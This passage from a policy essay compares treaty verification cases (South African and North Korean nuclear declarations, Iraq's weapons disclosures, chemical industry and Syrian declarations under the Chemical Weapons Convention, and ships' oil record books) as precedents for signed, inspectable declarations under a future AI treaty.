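On 24 March 1993 President de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had once had a "limited nuclear deterrent capability". Two inspectors were already at the Atomic Energy Corporation, working on the pilot plant's figures, and they visited some of the main weapons facilities the next day. Weapons experts then joined the team, which traced the bomb uranium through the transfer records and concluded that the weapons makers had returned all of it before the safeguards agreement took effect. The team found no sign that the initial inventory was incomplete or that any part of the programme survived. Von Baeckmann and colleagues add that some uncertainty remains, as it always will when a large programme first comes under inspection.

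South African officials had been helpful throughout, but not frank. In 1992 they let inspectors into a building in the Kalahari desert and told them that the air force used it as a store and workshop. The building stood over a shaft dug for a nuclear test. The officials said they did not know in detail what had been done there. The agency reported no evidence of nuclear testing, which was accurate because South Africa had abandoned the site in 1977 without conducting a test.

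Cooperation alone was therefore weak evidence of honesty. It was valuable because it gave inspectors access to records that plant staff had made years earlier, without expecting anyone to use them to check a declaration. Without the operating records, the South African imbalance might still look like missing bomb material. North Korea supplied few such records. Its report was specific enough for a laboratory to contradict, but the agency could not work out from the contradiction what had happened.

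### If someone had signed

Neither investigation was meant to convict an individual. If North Korea's minister of atomic energy had certified the initial report as true and complete, under criminal penalty, the glove-box samples would have been good evidence that the statement about a single separation was false. To show what he knew, prosecutors would have needed shift logs, written orders or plant staff, all of which his government controlled. If that government had directed the false account, it would have been unlikely to put him on trial for repeating it.

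The South African case is less obvious, because an official who certified the 1991 inventory would, as far as anyone has found, have been telling the truth, even though his government was hiding that it had built six bombs. The form required him to declare material but not its history. If he had lied in a signed answer to a direct question about past weapons work, he could have been prosecuted, and after the change of government in 1994, new prosecutors might have been willing to use that answer against him. But he would have had a strong defence in practice, since the president had kept the programme secret and an honest answer would have revealed it.

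Much of the evidence would also have been destroyed. South Africa's president ordered the destruction of the weapons programme's documents on 17 March 1993, a week before he disclosed the programme. The IAEA recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, because the papers could help someone build a bomb. Inspectors watched trucks take records into the desert to be burned.

Personal liability might even have hindered the inspectors, who relied on former plant staff to explain losses, breakdowns and gaps in the books. Staff who thought a wrong figure could send them or their director to prison would have had good reason to say less.

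## Iraq: false declarations, and a discrepancy that misled

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. *Resolution 687*, adopted on 3 April 1991, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

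Over the next 12 years Iraq submitted a series of declarations, several of them deliberately false. Inspectors exposed some of the lies with import records and other documents. They also found gaps they could not explain, and in 2003 American leaders presented one of those gaps as proof of weapons that no longer existed.

### Testing one version against another

Iraq at first declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. On 15 August 1991 the Council responded with *Resolution 707*, which demanded "full, final and complete disclosure". That phrase became the title of Iraq's declarations, which it had to rewrite repeatedly. It submitted a first set in May 1992, new biological and chemical versions in March 1995, another biological one that August, and more in 1996 and 1997.

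Inspectors kept every version, because a replaced declaration could still contradict a later one. UNSCOM (1995) gives an example from Salman Pak, at the time the only site where Iraq admitted to military research on bacteria. Iraq had declared that it moved all the equipment out before the wartime bombing and lost none of it there. Inspectors later produced evidence that Iraq had bought the site four filling machines of a type that can load bacteria into bombs. Iraq admitted the purchase and said that bombing had destroyed the machines.

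Iraq also used claims of destruction to make its weapons accounts balance. In March 1992 it disclosed that it had secretly destroyed many banned weapons the previous summer, including 89 missiles. The true number was 83, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995). Iraq appears to have added the other six to conceal undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. An operator who overstates the plutonium in his waste drums can hide missing material in the same way. Destroying the weapons without inspectors present breached Resolution 687 and made even Iraq's true claims very hard to verify.

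### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Until mid-1995 Iraq said that its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic research. UNSCOM's best evidence against this came from purchases of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, but a weapons plant needs tonnes. According to the Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation into the 2003 war, UNSCOM tried in autumn 1994 to draw up a material balance for the medium and for equipment, much as the IAEA does for plutonium.

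An Iraqi purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said that the medium was for hospitals and that the size of the order was a one-off mistake. By Iraq's own figures, however, its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the order would have lasted them at least 195 years, while the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

Other details of the order were also odd. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of up to 1 kg because it spoils soon after opening, but this order arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kg. It left out the types that Iraqi hospitals used most and consisted of types suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin. Inspectors also found evidence of more purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990, so the order was not a one-off mistake. Meanwhile, the health ministry kept buying its own medium by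 the kilogram.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the growth medium still in storage. Iraq said that the other 17 tonnes had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them after the war along with all the paperwork. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Nobody had resupplied the looted hospitals, although tonnes of the medium remained in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that a health ministry store had received the shipment, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

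Foreign suppliers added evidence that Iraq could not alter. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, though Iraq flatly denied it. Iraq had also falsified an end-user certificate (a buyer's formal assurance about where goods will go) for a fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria. The certificate named another site, but the fermenter was for Al Hakam, a secretive plant that Iraq described as an animal feed factory.

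None of this showed anyone making a weapon, so in April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council only of a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for biological weapons and used some of them. The case was strong because the hospital story failed every check inspectors could make, including several that did not depend on weighing material.

### Before and after Hussein Kamel's defection

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but denied having put them into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to the inspectors' investigations and "irrefutable evidence". Iraq also had a diplomatic motive, since it had offered to settle the biological question in return for progress towards ending sanctions. Instead, the admission apparently led the Security Council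 to put off any thought of lifting the oil embargo, as Aita (1995) reported in *Iraqi Biological Arms Program Sets Back Lifting of Sanctions*.

Iraq then drafted a new disclosure. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had calculated its production and medium consumption figures backwards to account for the missing 17 tonnes, and advised Iraq not to submit the disclosure. Iraq submitted it anyway on 4 August.

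Three days later Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel left Baghdad for Jordan. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons industries for years. The government quickly blamed him for hiding information and invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, back to Baghdad. On 17 August it disowned its disclosure of 4 August. On 20 August officials directed Ekéus to a farm they said was Kamel's, where the UNSCOM team found boxes of documents in a locked chicken house.

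| Subject | What inspectors had in early August 1995 | What they learned in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Records of the imports, and Iraq's admission that it had made two agents | Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and had used more agents and more sites |
| VX, a nerve agent | Iraq's claim of laboratory-scale work between April 1987 and September 1988 | Industrial-scale production, in a programme that ran from May 1985 to December 1990 |
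| Missile tests | Iraq's denial that it had tested chemical warheads | Three flight tests with chemical warheads |
| Records | Iraq's claim that it had destroyed them all in 1991 | More than half a million pages, mostly about nuclear work |

The inspectors had therefore established without a defector that the biological programme existed, but not that Iraq had loaded the agents into weapons. They had done less well on chemical weapons and missiles, where Ekéus had reported in June 1995 that most of the required work was complete. Iraq's declarations on both were detailed and partly true, which probably made the lies harder to detect.

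UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records that Ekéus first interviewed Kamel in Amman on 22 August. By then Iraq had already admitted filling the bombs and handed over the boxes, so the main disclosures did not come from Kamel's testimony. His departure mattered because the government could no longer control what he might reveal.

The new admissions also forced UNSCOM to reopen its count of chemical munitions, which had seemed settled, because Iraq had previously listed the biological warheads as chemical ones. The documents helped, but inspectors thought they were only a fraction of the biological programme's records. UNSCOM (1999), reporting after its inspectors had left Iraq, said it could not present a biological material balance because neither side had a firm basis.

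### Resolution 1441: a false-statement rule for a state

In November 2002, after UN weapons inspectors had been absent from Iraq for almost four years, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which sent them back and gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration". Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully" in carrying out, the resolution would constitute a further material breach. A material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend an agreement, in this case the 1991 ceasefire.

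The paragraph resembles the American false-statement offence but applies to a country. It is also broader, because it does not require that anyone knew of the error or that the error mattered. An honest miscount of warheads could have counted as the false statement.

On an ordinary reading, the word "and" meant that the rule applied only if Iraq both made a false declaration and failed to cooperate. The Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded instead that false statements or omissions would be enough by themselves. The department issued that opinion on 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration. A United Nations press release had also left the second condition out of its summary.

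The resolution did not say how anyone would establish that a statement was false, or to what standard of proof. It sent any breach to the Council "for assessment". *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, explains that the Council would then convene. A later draft resolution from the United States and Britain, which CBS News published, simply asserted that the declaration contained "false statements and omissions". Its sponsors withdrew it without a vote, and the invasion began in March 2003.

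No comparable rule applied to individual Iraqis. The Council's 1991 monitoring plan required Iraq to forbid its citizens to work on banned weapons, but Iraq issued no such ban until 14 February 2003. That ban, a presidential decree, covered people and companies in the private and mixed sectors, although the state had run the weapons programmes. As the inspectors summarised it, the decree prohibited making or importing weapons and did not mention false declarations.

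### Ten thousand litres of anthrax

Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to more than 12,000 pages, but UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), found little new information in it about banned weapons. The biological part was essentially a rearranged version of the 1997 text, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

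By the end of February inspectors had made more than 550 unannounced visits, and the samples they had tested were consistent with Iraq's declarations. They ordered Iraq to destroy one type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. None of the 28 people they asked to interview without government observers agreed at first, and only three later did.

UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) condensed about 100 open questions into 29 groups. A few were open because evidence conflicted with Iraq's account, but others lacked convincing evidence either way. Inspectors had detected no banned chemical or biological activity from the years they were absent.

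Anthrax was among the most serious items. Iraq said that it had made 8,445 litres, none of it after 1990, and had destroyed what remained at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC doubted the production figure for several reasons:

- Iraq was developing aircraft spray tanks that would have needed over 24,000 litres of agent, but by its own account had only about 3,400 litres of anthrax left after filling its bombs and warheads.
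- UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin, and a senior scientist said that the fermenters there had operated in early January 1991.
- That plant and Al Hakam could together have made about 7,000 litres in the first two weeks of January.
- Other information, which UNMOVIC did not publish, also put Iraq's total stock of biological agents about 7,000 litres above the declared amount.

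The growth medium could not settle the matter. Once Iraq had admitted making the agents, inspectors could account for the roughly 43 tonnes of medium it had imported to within a few per cent. But 7,000 litres of anthrax would take only 140 kg of yeast extract, about 0.3 per cent of that total, and Iraq had reported 167 kg lost or stolen. Uncertainty in the figures could therefore have hidden the whole batch. UNMOVIC decided that asking Iraq more questions about yeast extract would not make the figures more precise.

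UNMOVIC also disbelieved Iraq's account of the destruction. It had information that Iraq had moved its bulk agents away from Al Hakam during the war. Staff at the site were removing traces of weapons work in the summer of 1991, before inspectors arrived, so they were unlikely to have brought anthrax back. UNMOVIC therefore drew a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and "may still exist".

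That last step was weak, because evidence that Iraq had not destroyed the anthrax at Al Hakam did not show that Iraq had kept it. Staff could have destroyed it somewhere else. UNMOVIC partly allowed for this by inviting Iraq to prove destruction at a later date.

American officials had already gone much further. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by a later US commission on intelligence failures. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about the missing anthrax: "This is evidence, not conjecture. This is true." Fox News (2015) quotes those words alongside the explanation that emerged after the war.

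### What had happened to the anthrax

After the invasion, the CIA-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Its 2004 final report is often called the Duelfer report, after the group's head, Charles Duelfer. The chapter *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes that Iraq's weapons capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991" and that Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

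Rihab Taha, the scientist who had run Al Hakam, told interrogators that in April 1991 her staff moved at least some of the anthrax to a bungalow near one of Saddam's palaces, The Washington Times (2005) reports. Later that year they treated it with chemicals and dumped it within sight of the palace, on land surrounded by barracks of the Special Republican Guard. They were too frightened to tell the regime, so Taha and other officials kept telling inspectors that the missing anthrax had never existed. In March 2003 Iraq was still promising a method to verify how much anthrax it had destroyed (UN News, *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles*, 2003), but tests at the declared site could not have accounted for anthrax dumped near a palace.

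UNMOVIC was therefore right to reject Iraq's story about the destruction. It was probably also right that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* cites a former member of the programme who said that staff had used about 550 kg of supposedly lost medium to produce the undeclared anthrax. The group could not confirm this with documents or physical evidence. It also could not prove that Iraq had destroyed everything, but it judged the chance that any undeclared anthrax had survived until 2003 to be very small.

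The inference failed because Taha's staff were lying to hide the dump from their own government. Iraq had lied so often to protect its weapons that this looked like another such lie. Import records and documents had exposed earlier lies by showing what Iraq had bought and done, but the evidence that anthrax still existed in 2003 was mainly Iraq's failure to prove that it was gone.

If Taha had certified the biological declaration under criminal penalty, her later account would have been strong evidence that she knew it was false. It would have supported a conviction for lying about 1991, but not a finding that Iraq had anthrax in 2003. A minister who signed in her place might have had a good defence, because the Iraq Survey Group could not establish how far up the chain of command people knew about the dumping. Evidence suggested that her superior, Ahmad Murtada, knew, but he denied it.

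The threat of prosecution also affected what investigators could learn. Many captured officials avoided implicating themselves and blamed people who were dead, had fled or were not in custody. Iraq's government had similarly blamed Kamel in August 1995, within a week of his departure.

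## Chemical industry declarations: from a company's form to an international inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. Under it, ordinary companies file declarations every year, whereas Iraq's declarations came from a government already under suspicion. Many industrial chemicals are also weapons ingredients, so companies must tell their government what they make and use. The government declares the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit plants to check them. In the United States, a named official signs the company's form, much as an executive would sign an AI declaration.

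### One factory's figures

The convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three schedules. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies facing inspection, gives the inspection threshold for each. Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, have little or no peaceful use, and inspectors may visit any declared production facility. Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and the threshold ranges from 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, the threshold is 200 tonnes. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes of certain other organic chemicals can also be inspected, because their equipment could make weapons.

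Take an invented ink factory that uses thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The factory declares that it processed 38 tonnes last year. Inspectors look at its invoices, waste records and stocktakes and work out a mass balance, the chemical industry's version of the nuclear calculation:

opening stock 4 + purchases 52 − resales 1 − waste 0.5 − closing stock 6.5 = 48 tonnes

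Production records can help to explain the 10-tonne discrepancy. If the factory made enough ink to use up 48 tonnes, the declaration was wrong but nothing is missing. If it made only enough to use up 38, someone has to explain where the other 10 tonnes went.

### The inspectors' mandate and findings

The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm based on the risk a plant poses and when inspectors last visited. It must give a Schedule 2 plant at least 48 hours' notice. The inspectors bring a mandate, signed by the OPCW's Director-General, that names the site, the team and the aims of the visit. They usually have to check that the declared data are correct, that the plant has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, and that nobody is diverting scheduled chemicals to weapons.

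The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* forbids inspectors from exceeding their mandate. They can establish that the ink factory processed 48 tonnes, but their mandate does not instruct them to find out which manager knew. They may interview staff only in the presence of government representatives, who can object to questions. Factory staff normally take any samples while the inspectors watch.

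Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors present written preliminary findings. The team leader signs them, and a government representative countersigns to show he has seen them. The OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) puts "declared" and "verified" figures side by side, so the factory's entry would show 38 declared and 48 verified. The company sees a draft and can suggest corrections. The confidential final report follows within days, with any government comments attached.

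The UK guide describes three labels for differences between the declaration and what inspectors found:

| Label | Typical cause | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | A wrong address, owner or production range | The company corrects its next declaration |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant or activity, or a considerably inaccurate quantity | The company and government correct and resubmit the declaration |
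| Uncertainty | Inspectors lacked the records or access they needed to complete the mass balance or rule out Schedule 1 production | The Director-General asks the government for clarification and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council of member states |

The factory's 10-tonne error would probably count as an issue requiring further attention. If the factory had lost its purchase records, inspectors might instead record an uncertainty, which is more serious because it suggests to other members that the country is not complying. Britain could also prosecute the company for failing to keep adequate records, without proving that its declaration was false.

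Inspectors recorded issues requiring further attention at 19 industry inspections in 2016 (OPCW, 2017), 23 in 2017 (OPCW, 2018) and 13 in 2018 (OPCW, 2019). This category includes both honest mistakes and lies, and the usual remedy for either is a corrected form.

### What the American official signs

American companies file their declarations with the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. A "responsible official" gives a name and title and certifies that he or she has reviewed the attached documents and that the information is true and complete "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Each declared plant site needs its own form and certification. To correct an earlier declaration, the company ticks a box for amendments and the official signs again.

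The certification for foreign investment reviews does not mention knowledge and belief. On the chemical form, an official who believed the figure of 38 tonnes would have signed a true statement, even though the figure was wrong. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove what the official believed just to show that the certification was false.

The sentence about reviewing the documents could be more useful to prosecutors. An official who signed without opening the file has made a false statement about his own conduct, and a colleague's testimony or a computer log might prove it without any chemical measurements. Prosecutors would still have to show that the lie was material.

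Companies can also file online through the Web-DESI system. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Web-DESI Certification Letter*, the company agrees that every submission certifies the information to the best of the company's knowledge and belief. The bureau gives each site a password shared by everyone authorised to view, edit or submit its declarations. Sharing a password loses much of the advantage of a signature, because investigators may first have to work out who sent the form. An AI agreement that used electronic filing would need a separate login for each signer.

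The company also agrees to keep the records behind its declarations. Part 721 of the regulations sets the period at five years.

### Penalties for lying and for refusing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 719* lists the penalties under the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 and a related law on imports. The civil amounts below are as printed in the regulation, before inflation adjustments.

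| Conduct | Maximum civil penalty | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Wilfully refusing or obstructing an inspection | $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | One year |
| Wilfully failing to keep records or submit reports | $5,000 per violation | One year |
| Wilfully importing Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals illegally | $50,000 per violation | Ten years, including for company officers who knowingly take part |
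| Developing or using a chemical weapon | $100,000 per violation | Life, or the death penalty if someone dies |

None of these offences expressly covers a false declaration. A prosecutor might argue that filing false figures amounts to failing to submit a report "in accordance with" the regulations, but section 1001, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, fits more naturally. Judging by the maximum sentences alone, a manager would risk more prison time by signing a false declaration than by refusing to let inspectors in.

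The bureau investigates violations of the 1998 act and prepares civil cases, but the State Department formally starts them and issues the penalties. A company that contests the charge can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

In the best-known prosecution under the act, federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon after she spread toxic chemicals on the car door, letterbox and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because it did not think Congress had meant the act to cover such a local crime. The case did not involve a declaration, a company certification or an OPCW inspection.

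### Syria's 20 amendments

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The chemicals it declared and sent abroad in 2014 have all since been destroyed, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The main weakness of the declaration was that it was incomplete.

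In 2014 the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate gaps in Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme. By October 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, acknowledging parts of the programme it had previously left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. Each admission was evidence that the previous version was incomplete, which inspectors could establish without laboratory analysis.

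An amended declaration does not prove that the government lied in the earlier one, and governments would stop making corrections if inspectors treated each one as a confession. But by 2024 Syria had been correcting its declaration for a decade, and most of the team's questions were still open. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) counts 26 issues since 2014, seven of them resolved. The other 19 involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

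Syria also made denials that inspectors could test. Al-Bab (2020) reported that Syria insisted one facility had never produced chemical weapons, but that a review of the evidence, including samples, indicated the facility had made nerve agents or loaded them into weapons. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to resolve its outstanding issues and declare all its remaining weapons. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights under the convention.

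### After the change of government

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW holds that Syria's obligations continue regardless of who governs. The new authorities are therefore responsible for the declaration that Assad's government wrote, and they have helped inspectors disprove it.

Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, and the OPCW's Office of Special Missions took over the declaration work that June. The OPCW's October 2025 report (OPCW, 2025) records the first monthly report from the new Syrian authorities. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 sites beyond those Syria had originally declared. Inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites.

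Syria added 42 of the aerial bombs to its declaration, and inspectors verified their destruction in August. The OPCW's head called this the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency.

The authorities also handed over 34 boxes of documents in January 2026 and more than 7,500 further pages in March. *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), also from the state agency, reports that the total was about 100,000 documents by October. Despite this cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

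The OPCW still did not consider the declaration accurate and complete in May 2026. In November its new head said that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and that it might have to pause destruction in Syria (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

The documents and former staff could help show who knew in 2013 that the declaration was incomplete, but they became available very late for a false-statement case. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge under section 1001, so the deadline for a certification signed in 2013 would have passed by the end of 2018.

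A fresh certification with each amendment would have extended the period, because each would have been a new statement. Later signers would also have had more trouble claiming ignorance, since by the twentieth amendment they would have had years of warnings from inspectors that the declaration had gaps. Those warnings would not prove that a signer knew about a particular bomb, but they would make it hard to believe that the signer never doubted that the declaration was complete.

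In September 2026, Syrian authorities were preparing a first court hearing over the use of chemical weapons, according to *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (Massoud, 2026). Using such weapons is a much graver crime than misreporting them.

### Triggering inspections automatically

The convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites, with only 12 hours' notice. According to the UK guide, no country has ever requested one, even though Syria's declaration had been in doubt for years. Requesting a challenge inspection amounts to an accusation, as it does with the IAEA's special inspections, and Syria had a powerful ally in Russia.

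In June 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research group at Uppsala University, published a proposal that tries to avoid this problem in a future AI treaty. The proposal, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time. The researchers call this a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate, although it is less than half.

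They propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly in how it involves industry. Its main tool would be a global monitoring network that collects data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as hardware telemetry that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites to follow up anomalies and requests from member states, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities. An unusual pattern of computing could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

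Governments would still have to agree on the trigger. If the network tested 500 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the results, it would produce about 60 false alarms a year. Governments would have to decide how many they could tolerate, as nuclear inspectors do. A company that wanted to cheat could also stop sending voluntary telemetry.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues give other reasons why the comparison with chemical weapons fails. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so detecting heavy use does not show whether it was dangerous. Inspectors at the OPCW and IAEA earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would also need constant revision as the technology changed.

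Company declarations could make the alarms easier to handle. If a company had already reported a large training run at the flagged site, inspectors could first check whether the run's reported dates and electricity use matched the anomaly.

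## Ships' oil records: a treaty record that leads to personal convictions

MARPOL, the main treaty against pollution from ships, requires large ships to log what they do with oil and oily waste. A person who signs a false log can go to prison, whereas the usual remedy for a wrong declaration in the chemical industry is a corrected form. American prosecutors have used false logs to convict engineers, captains and shipping companies, often when the pollution itself happened on the high seas and they could not have charged it directly. This log is probably the closest precedent among current treaty records for a signed AI declaration.

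### What the crew must record

Oil and water leak from a ship's machinery and collect at the bottom of the hull as bilge water. The crew may pump it overboard only after running it through a separator that removes most of the oil. A meter tests the water that comes out and should stop the discharge if the oil content exceeds 15 parts per million. Heavy fuel also leaves sludge, which the crew burns in an incinerator or delivers to a port. All this takes time and money, and some crews avoid it with a "magic pipe", a hose or pipe that bypasses the separator and carries the waste into the sea.

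The ship has to account for its waste in an Oil Record Book. The American version of the rules, the eCFR's *Oil Record Book*, requires one on tankers of at least 150 gross tons and other ships of at least 400. The crew must promptly log each discharge of bilge water, disposal of sludge, delivery of fuel and failure of the filtering equipment, among other operations. Tankers must also keep a second part of the book for cargo and ballast.

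The officer in charge signs each completed operation in the oil record book, and the master (the ship's captain) signs each completed page. Ships must keep the book for three years after the last entry, according to *Oil record book*, a guide from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA). AMSA has allowed electronic books since February 2025.

An engineer who signs an entry describes work he did or supervised, usually that day. If the entry is false, prosecutors can prove he knew it much more easily than they could with a chief executive who signed a false annual compute total. The master who signs is closer to the executive, because he may not have watched the pumps. Nobody in the company's offices ashore signs the book.

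### How inspectors test the book

Port authorities may inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, a practice called port state control. The U.S. Coast Guard's *PCV Policy Letter 06-01* tells American inspectors to look for oil record entries that cannot be true. In one example, the record shows a separator processing 30 cubic metres of oily water in three hours, although its maximum rate of five cubic metres an hour would allow only 15.

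Inspectors can also estimate how much sludge a ship should have produced, which is normally 1 to 2 per cent of the heavy fuel it burned. A ship that burns 45 cubic metres a day for 30 days should produce 13.5 to 27 cubic metres of sludge. If the crew can account for only 5, at least 8.5 are missing by this rule of thumb. The fuel figures come from the engineering log, which someone falsifying the oil record may not have thought to change.

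Inspectors also make physical checks. They compare the levels in the tanks with the latest entries in the oil records. They examine the pipework for loose bolts, fresh paint and spare sections that would fit between two flanges to make a bypass. They have the crew run the separator for 15 to 20 minutes and watch whether the tank that feeds it empties at the right rate. If the crew cannot operate the separator, they may not have been using it.

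A discrepancy may still be innocent, as it may be in a nuclear plant. Some sludge tanks have heating coils that evaporate water, so the level can fall without any discharge. International Registries, which administers the Marshall Islands ship register, also warns that tank measurements have limited accuracy. The U.S. Coast Guard tells inspectors not to treat any single observation as conclusive. If they have clear grounds for suspicion, they can open the discharge pipe, check the meter's wiring and question the crew, preferably without the chief engineer present.

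The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted new inspection procedures in late 2025 that keep this progression from an initial to a more detailed inspection. The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *TA004 IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026) advises shipowners that the new text leaves much less room for "paper compliance" by crews who do not know how to carry out shipboard procedures.

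Crews have found simple ways to get false readings from the oil meter, which is a form of hardware telemetry. For example, if they run clean water through the meter while pumping waste overboard by another route, the meter records a legal discharge that matches the false entry in the oil record book. Chip logs would have the same weakness if an AI company could control what the logging equipment measured.

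### Why the lie is easier to prosecute than the dumping

MARPOL relies mainly on flag states, the countries where ships are registered, to punish violations. If inspectors in another country suspect a violation, the treaty provides for a report to the flag state. The United States also applies the treaty through its Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships. Anyone who knowingly violates the treaty, the act or its regulations commits a class D felony, which carries up to six years in prison.

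For foreign ships, however, the act applies only in American ports and navigable waters. The Fifth Circuit (2016) explained that a man named Fafalios broke international law when he dumped bilge water from the *Trident Navigator* in international waters, but could not be prosecuted for it under the act. Prosecutors instead charged him over the record book that was aboard when the ship entered American waters.

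The leading case on this approach began with another ship, the *Pacific Ruby*, a Marshall Islands tanker that carried oil to ports on the Gulf of Mexico. One of its engineers told the Coast Guard about illegal discharges and said the chief engineer, Kun Yun Jho, had tampered with the pollution-detection equipment. Inspectors boarded at Port Neches, Texas, discussed the record book with Jho and concluded that the ship appeared to comply. They found evidence supporting the tip only when they inspected the ship again at another port.

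Prosecutors charged Jho and the ship's owner, Overseas Shipholding Group, with conspiracy, making false statements under section 1001, and eight counts of knowingly failing to maintain an oil record book. Each record-book count matched a date on which the ship had entered an American port with a false book. The trial judge let the section 1001 charge stand but dismissed the eight record-book counts as contrary to international law. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reinstated them in *United States of America v. Kun Yun Jho*, an opinion by Judge Garza (2008).

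| Argument against the record-book charges | The Fifth Circuit's reply |
|---|---|
| The only duty is to make entries, and the crew made the false ones at sea | "Maintain" also means that the book must be accurate, or at least not knowingly inaccurate, when the ship enters port. Otherwise a crew could falsify the whole book just outside American waters |
| A ship is subject to the law of its flag state | That rule applies chiefly on the high seas. In port, the local government has jurisdiction too |
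| The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only fines for most pollution offences by foreign ships in the territorial sea | That limit covers ships off the coast and does not extend to offences committed in port |
| Eight counts punish the same conduct eight times | The trial court should decide this, because the facts were not yet clear enough |

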